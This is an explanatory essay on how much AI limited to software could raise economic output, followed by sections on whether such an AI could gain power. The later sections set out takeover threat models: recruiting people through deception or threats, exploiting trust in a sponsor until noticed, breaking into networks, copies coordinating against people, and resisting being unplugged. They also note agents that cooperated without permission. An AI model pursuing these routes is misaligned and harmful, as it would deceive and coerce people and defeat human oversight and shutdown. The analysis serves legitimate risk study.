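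History offers examples of both high and low elasticities. Barnett points out that as machines took over farming, agriculture shrank to 1 or 2 percent of the US economy, because people didn't want unlimited food. But in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, power looms made textiles a larger part of the economy by making cloth cheaper.

The growth estimates in Epoch AI's essay also assume that about half of the people who lose remote jobs move to non-remote work. If 34 of every 100 workers are remote and 17 of them switch, the number of non-remote workers rises from 66 to 83. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to about 1.9 times its original level instead of 1.5 times, close to the doubling in Barnett's pessimistic case. In his optimistic case, with an elasticity of 10, the economy grows more than tenfold.

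Barnett considers a tenfold expansion probable. That would mean growth of more than 25 percent a year if it took a decade, while a doubling over the same period would mean more than 7 percent. He imagines tens of billions of digital workers multiplying the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000. That is far more workers than estimates suggest existing chips could run.

### Whether access or copies matter more

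The remote-worker proxy can be wrong about which tasks an AI can reach and how much of each task it can do. The production function shows which error affects output more.

Suppose an AI can't do about a fifth of remote work because it lacks a body, an identity or a colleague on site, so the share it can reach falls from 0.34 to 0.27. Alternatively, suppose it can reach the full 0.34 but there are only enough chips to multiply remote work by 100 instead of 1,000. The table compares the two shortfalls, again assuming that nobody changes jobs.

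| Elasticity | 1,000 times the remote work, share 0.34 | 100 times the remote work, share 0.34 | 1,000 times the remote work, share 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 303 | 31 | 235 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, removing nine tenths of the copies makes almost no difference, while removing a fifth of the reachable work cuts the gain by more than a quarter. With an elasticity of 10, removing nine tenths of the copies cuts output by about nine tenths, while removing a fifth of the reachable work reduces it much less.

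This happens because output has a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1. The ceiling depends on the share and the elasticity but not on the number of copies. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is 1 ÷ (1 − α), or about 1.52 for a share (α) of 0.34, and a thousandfold increase in remote work already brings output very close to it. When the elasticity is well above 1, output has no ceiling and grows almost in proportion to the number of copies once remote work is plentiful.

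If the elasticity is low, a forecaster who uses the proxy should worry most about whether the AI has a sponsor, on-site staff and connected machines. If it is high, these matter less than the number of copies of the AI, which a teleworkable share doesn't reflect.

These results are about AI that firms across the economy use. An AI that isn't working for anyone doesn't have to serve the whole economy and could choose projects that are almost entirely digital. But if 1,000 copies offered to make logos, the price of a logo would fall. Together they would earn much less than 1,000 times what one copy would earn alone, unless customers wanted far more logos at the lower price.

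### Estimating the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity between remote and other work for an increase as large as a thousandfold. Epoch AI's essay estimates it from the pandemic and from other pairs of inputs.

About a third of US workers moved to remote work in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Many people had also stopped working, which could explain much of the fall. Barnett reasons that if remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work, the economy would have shrunk far more. When he fitted the production function to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns that the exact figure isn't reliable.

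Barnett considers another explanation, that many people who worked in person before 2020 could always have done their jobs from home. In that case, the pandemic shows that the remote share is large but little about the elasticity. He argues that the distinction hardly matters, because automating a large share of work would also have a very large effect. But the effects differ greatly in size. With a share of 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in remote work only doubles output.

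Barnett's second estimate uses the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers, since remote jobs often require a degree. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be nearer 4 because researchers had published too many low results. With an elasticity of 4, the thousandfold increase would multiply output by about 240.

Skilled workers are an imperfect stand-in for software, however. A graduate can carry boxes if the firm is short of people in the yard, and some skilled workers, such as surgeons, work with their hands. Studies of how easily firms replace one kind of worker with another therefore partly reflect people's ability to do physical work, which a software-only AI doesn't have.

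Barnett's pessimistic value for the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work is 0.5, which comes from studies of food and other goods. Other goods can't feed a hungry person, so he considers 0.5 about as low as the elasticity could plausibly be.

A critic replied in March 2025 that both ends of this range are too high. The tasks that moved home in 2020 were the easiest to move, so they are weak evidence about the tasks that stayed. Government payments also supported the economy that year. At the lower end, the figure for food was closer to an informed guess than a measurement, and studies of how industries buy materials and services from each other have found elasticities much nearer zero.

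### How a high elasticity can fall

The critic also objects that the elasticity might change as AI spreads. It could start near 10, as Barnett supposes, and later fall below 1.

A hypothetical economy has only accounting firms and bricklaying firms. Three quarters of the accountants' work is remote, compared with a quarter of the bricklayers'. Within each firm, remote work can hardly replace the other work, so the elasticity of substitution between them is only 0.01. But customers switch very readily between accounting and bricklaying when prices change.

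When AI makes remote work cheap, accounting becomes cheaper relative to bricklaying, so customers buy more of it. Bricklaying firms shrink, and the workers they no longer need move to accounting firms to do the work that can't be done remotely. At this stage, the economy as a whole behaves as if remote work could easily replace other work, with an elasticity of substitution of about 10.

Eventually nearly everyone who does non-remote work is at an accounting firm. Each new set of accounts still needs some of that work, such as counting stock, and nobody is left to do it, so output stops at about 2.3 times its starting level. If accounting is 99 percent remote, output reaches about 50 times its starting level. Barnett's equation, which keeps the elasticity at 10 throughout, gives about 300 times from a similar starting point.

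Real customers would be less willing than those in the example to give up walls for accounts. The example shows only that an elasticity measured today isn't enough to determine what happens after a thousandfold change. Making the customers more realistic would not justify the high estimate, though, because people who insist on walls would run into the shortage of bricklayers sooner.

An elasticity can also rise if firms redesign their work, for example by installing connected scales. But such changes help by letting software reach more of the work, which adding copies of the AI wouldn't do by itself.

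### Weak links

Economists call a task a weak link if a shortage of it limits everything else. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a weak-link model in which every task is essential. In this model, an economy's output can be no larger than the amount of its scarcest task, even if it has an infinite amount of every other task.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Part of their evidence comes from research on how easily machines replace workers. One review found an average of 0.3, and more recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise, which makes replacement look easier, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

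Their other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to computers. It fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If the elasticity were above 1, so much cheap computing should have raised that share.

If an elasticity of 0.3 also applied between remote and other work, Barnett's equation would give a gain of only about 20 percent, no matter how many copies there were. The comparison is rough because Jones and Tonetti divide work into many tasks, while Barnett divides it into two groups.

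Their study of the past bears more directly on the choice between speed and access. They estimate that 87 percent of US business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. Better machines raised productivity mainly because firms kept finding more tasks for them to do.

The 87 percent figure is uncertain. No official record shows which tasks machines took over each year, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. They call this a "heroic measurement" and describe their numbers as preliminary.

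AI might eventually use its speed to expand the range of work it can do. A million copies of an AI could design cheaper robots, and the robots could then lay bricks. Barnett's equation leaves out this kind of progress, which is one reason he considers even his optimistic case conservative in some respects.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation produces new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. Even so, growth accelerates slowly. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes grow without limit, but only from around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that need people. An AI confined to software would not reach that point until someone built machines for the physical tasks.

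Critics who expect faster growth disagree partly about when automation will happen. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects it earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and so puts growth at 30 percent a year or more by 2040, compared with 13 percent in their fastest case. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

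Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but that damaging just one link can do great harm. For example, a person who used AI to hack the financial system would need access to only one part of the economy.

### What happened when AI sped up programming

Software firms provide the best test so far, because AI has made writing code much faster and each later step leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active on the same date a year earlier.

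A programmer saves a set of changes as a "commit". When the changes are ready, she opens a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review them and add them to the main program. A "release" is a version that people can install. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
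|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers made about 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more releases. Padding can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits, though it may account for some of the extra lines of code, since AI agents tend to write longer code than people do.

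Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to the results for the simplest tools, which only complete lines of code. The best fit had an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. With that value and the weights they estimated, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. The agents that worked alongside programmers raised releases by about 20 percent, probably in part because they also helped with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

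The extra software hasn't yet attracted more use. Three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them.

The study can't show what happened inside companies that keep their code private. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have done so just as they were getting busier. When Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two non-AI tools, they found little or no lasting increase in commits, which suggests most of the AI effect is real.

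### When people can't review fast enough

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's private records to study 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. After removing the effects of company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.46-fold increase to AI. They consider this close to a best case, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending.

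Developers' output has grown much less than their use of AI computing. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The real gap is somewhat smaller if developers were switching from Cursor, another AI tool, because the figures leave out spending on it.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

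Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat, and AI-written changes didn't lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues warn that these measures could miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Another reason for caution is that the AI judges accepted too much AI work on freelance projects.

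A person could review code, choose which features to build and publish a release from home, so a teleworkability figure would include all of this as work open to AI. But these steps limited output because firms still relied on people to do them. The digital share in the project formula should therefore include only work that the AI can do without waiting for anyone, which may be much less than the share a person could do from home.

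This kind of bottleneck can ease without robots. The company partly reduced its shortage of reviewers by letting AI review more code. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between writing and releasing software to narrow as tools take on later stages. The wholesaler's owner could likewise let the AI pay small invoices without asking him.

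## Does lacking a body keep an AI from gaining power?

A bookkeeper at a wholesaler with twenty employees holds 5 percent of the firm's jobs. But a thief with her login could empty the firm's bank account in an afternoon, while a thief who took over all ten jobs in the firm's yard could steal only what was there. The share of jobs that involve a kind of work measures how many people do it, not how much someone could achieve by controlling it.

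The 37 percent figure for jobs that can be done remotely is almost no help in judging whether a software-only AI could gain power, meaning the ability to get its way when people object, and to keep doing so. Few people break into computer systems, trade for investment funds, research weapons or run election campaigns, so these occupations barely affect the figure. Yet a small group in any of them can sometimes ruin a bank or swing a close vote. The figure also includes millions of office support jobs that would give an AI little power, and leaves out people who have to be on site to keep power stations running.

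### The argument that a body isn't necessary

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore also about a large population of AIs without bodies. He doesn't assume that each AI is cleverer than a person. The several hundred million AI copies he imagines would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to one, and the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one.

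Karnofsky argues that these AIs could earn money from trading and research, recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. He expects that firms and governments would already be using AI throughout the economy, possibly including to operate machines. He leaves open whether AIs would ever turn against people and considers only what would happen if they did.

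Amodei calls AI's lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to his view that a country of AI geniuses could take over the world if it chose to. He replies that the AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of robots. He also doubts that control requires physical presence, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He doesn't think AI is likely to turn against people, but he considers it a real risk.

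Both arguments depend on four premises:

- The AI is skilled enough to make money, win people over and get into computer systems.
- There are enough copies to rival human organizations.
- The copies work toward the same goal.
- People or connected machines carry out the physical steps.

Amodei is right that people often act for strangers, but they usually do so because they trust the firm behind the request, like the wholesaler's foreman. An AI that turned against its sponsor could exploit this trust until somebody noticed. If people knew an AI was acting for nobody, it would need willing accomplices, like the Americans who helped the North Korean workers.

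Karnofsky's comparison also leaves out people's control over the hardware that AIs run on. People on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, and we couldn't easily reach them, whereas AIs run on computers in buildings that people own, supply with electricity and can walk into. Karnofsky accepts that people could unplug the servers and that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AIs to find some way to protect itself.

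### How well AI persuades people

An AI that needs people to do physical tasks for it must be able to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved the ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

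| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

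The AI's lead seems to come from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only matched the coached debaters. Replies with more factual claims were more persuasive even when some of the claims were false, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

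In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

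A brief persuasive effect is enough to get a single favor, such as a small payment, but an AI that needs a technician to keep its servers running for years would have to persuade him repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test repeated conversations. Their participants had also agreed to chat with a stranger for pay, and risked at most a pound. Someone who could lose his job or go to prison might be much harder to persuade. Identity checks on messaging platforms might also stop the AI from reaching him.

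### How well AI breaks into computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment.

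Both simulations started after the attacker had already gained access, and nobody was defending the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The test took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Its run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

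| Simulated network | Model | AISI's report | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

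GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The cost is less than the bookkeeper earns in a day at $30 an hour.

The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. A setup error also let the models start with more access than AISI had intended, though they had no login details. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he also thought the simulated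 network might be more secure than many real ones, and AISI considers the results a conservative estimate of what the models can do.

An AI acting for nobody might have to use a weaker model, because a company can cut off access to a model it runs itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and its developer can't then withdraw it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at cyberattacks. They may take longer to match the most recent advances.

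Breaking into a network is also different from keeping control of what it runs. An intruder with an administrator's account could read a firm's files, stop its work and perhaps command its connected machines. But the firm's staff could disconnect the computers, restore their data from backups and operate some of the machines by hand. Nobody fought back in these tests, so they don't show how long an AI could keep its access, let alone whether it could hold on to a factory or a power station.

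### Whether the copies would work together

Copies of an AI with different owners may have trouble cooperating. Each firm wants its AI to serve the firm and will probably use other AI systems to check that it does. Two AIs that wanted to conspire would also need a reason to trust each other, since a person could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Any reliable way for AIs to verify each other's intentions might also help people verify those intentions.

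On the other hand, copies of the same model might predict each other's behavior well. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's essay, accepts that such copies could probably cooperate if they turned against people. It also cautions that humans evolved together for hundreds of thousands of years and still struggle to make promises that others can trust. The 1,200 agents that exchanged messages during OpenAI's test show that AIs at one company can cooperate without permission, but not that AIs from rival companies would.

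Even willing copies of an AI need managers, as any large workforce does, and how hard they are to manage depends on the work. The critique suggests that a million drones watching a city might be easier to manage than 1,000 office workers, whose tasks depend on one another. But more capable AIs could manage the others, and scientific research may divide into separate projects more easily than office work does.

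An AI that relies on human helpers also risks being reported. If a plan needs 20 people and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 36 percent chance that nobody does. With 100 people, the chance falls to 0.6 percent. But someone hired for a single harmless-looking errand may have nothing to report.

### How companies and rival states might respond

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* questions how quickly AIs could turn discoveries into money or weapons. A new medicine needs trials and approval, and a new machine needs prototypes and parts. Competitors would lobby against the company that owned the AI. The company could raise money on its discoveries before it had anything to sell, but only if investors believed in them.

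Governments would probably be involved from the start. At 2021 prices, the computing Karnofsky assumes for training the first human-level AI would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. According to the critique, the United States and China would compete for this technology, and the first to get it would lead by perhaps six months to two years. The trailing country might even attack the other's AI facilities.

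However, this rivalry could give AI some of the physical power it lacks. Competing governments would be tempted to let AI operate drones, mines and weapons, and to protect the AI's data centers from attack. The country in second place would also have little time to make its AI safe. According to the critique, a takeover probably wouldn't require hundreds of millions of copies, but Karnofsky's conclusion is plausible.

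Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between countries wouldn't protect people if the AIs on every side cooperated with each other. His argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that the copies share a goal. If each country's AI stayed loyal to that country, an AI that turned against people would face other AIs as well as human opponents.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

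### Whether AI could do without the people who maintain it

Yamakawa (2024) argues that the ability to sustain oneself in the physical world is fundamentally different from intelligence. An AI might design power stations better than any engineer and still lose electricity because it can't replace a failed cable.

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair its power stations and data centers. To keep growing, it would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them, and build more data centers and power sources.

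Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots and practical knowledge. Lee points to sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't. He thinks humanoid robots lack good enough hands and break down too often. He expects firms to prefer specialized machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job, with a person nearby to do the rest. A mine in Chile that used such machines would still need someone on site.

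Cotra thinks that software holds robots back more than their bodies do, so better AI would make robots much more useful. She also expects companies to automate chip and power production as fast as they can, because it would be profitable.

Lee argues that much knowledge isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

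People could also do physical work for an AI. Lee thinks AI could run a society whose workers wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could affordably replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, and doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra asks whether a few thousand workers might be enough if millions of robots did most of the physical work.

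An AI that still needs people can't kill them all without destroying itself. But Cotra considers it plausible that an AI could take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on farmers for food, and the farmers could rarely use that dependence against them, because any farmer who stopped work without the others was easy to punish.

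People who run a data center can turn off the power, which is quicker than going on strike. But they have to know that something is wrong and accept the disruption. If the wholesaler's orders, payroll and phones all ran on the AI, the firm would lose all of them at once. The owner might hesitate in case it was a false alarm, and a government whose whole economy depended on AI would have far more reason to hesitate.

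People's leverage over an AI depends partly on how many of them it needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, far more than an AI could easily threaten or win over. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or frightened helpers could be enough. She would like researchers to work out the current number and track how it changes.
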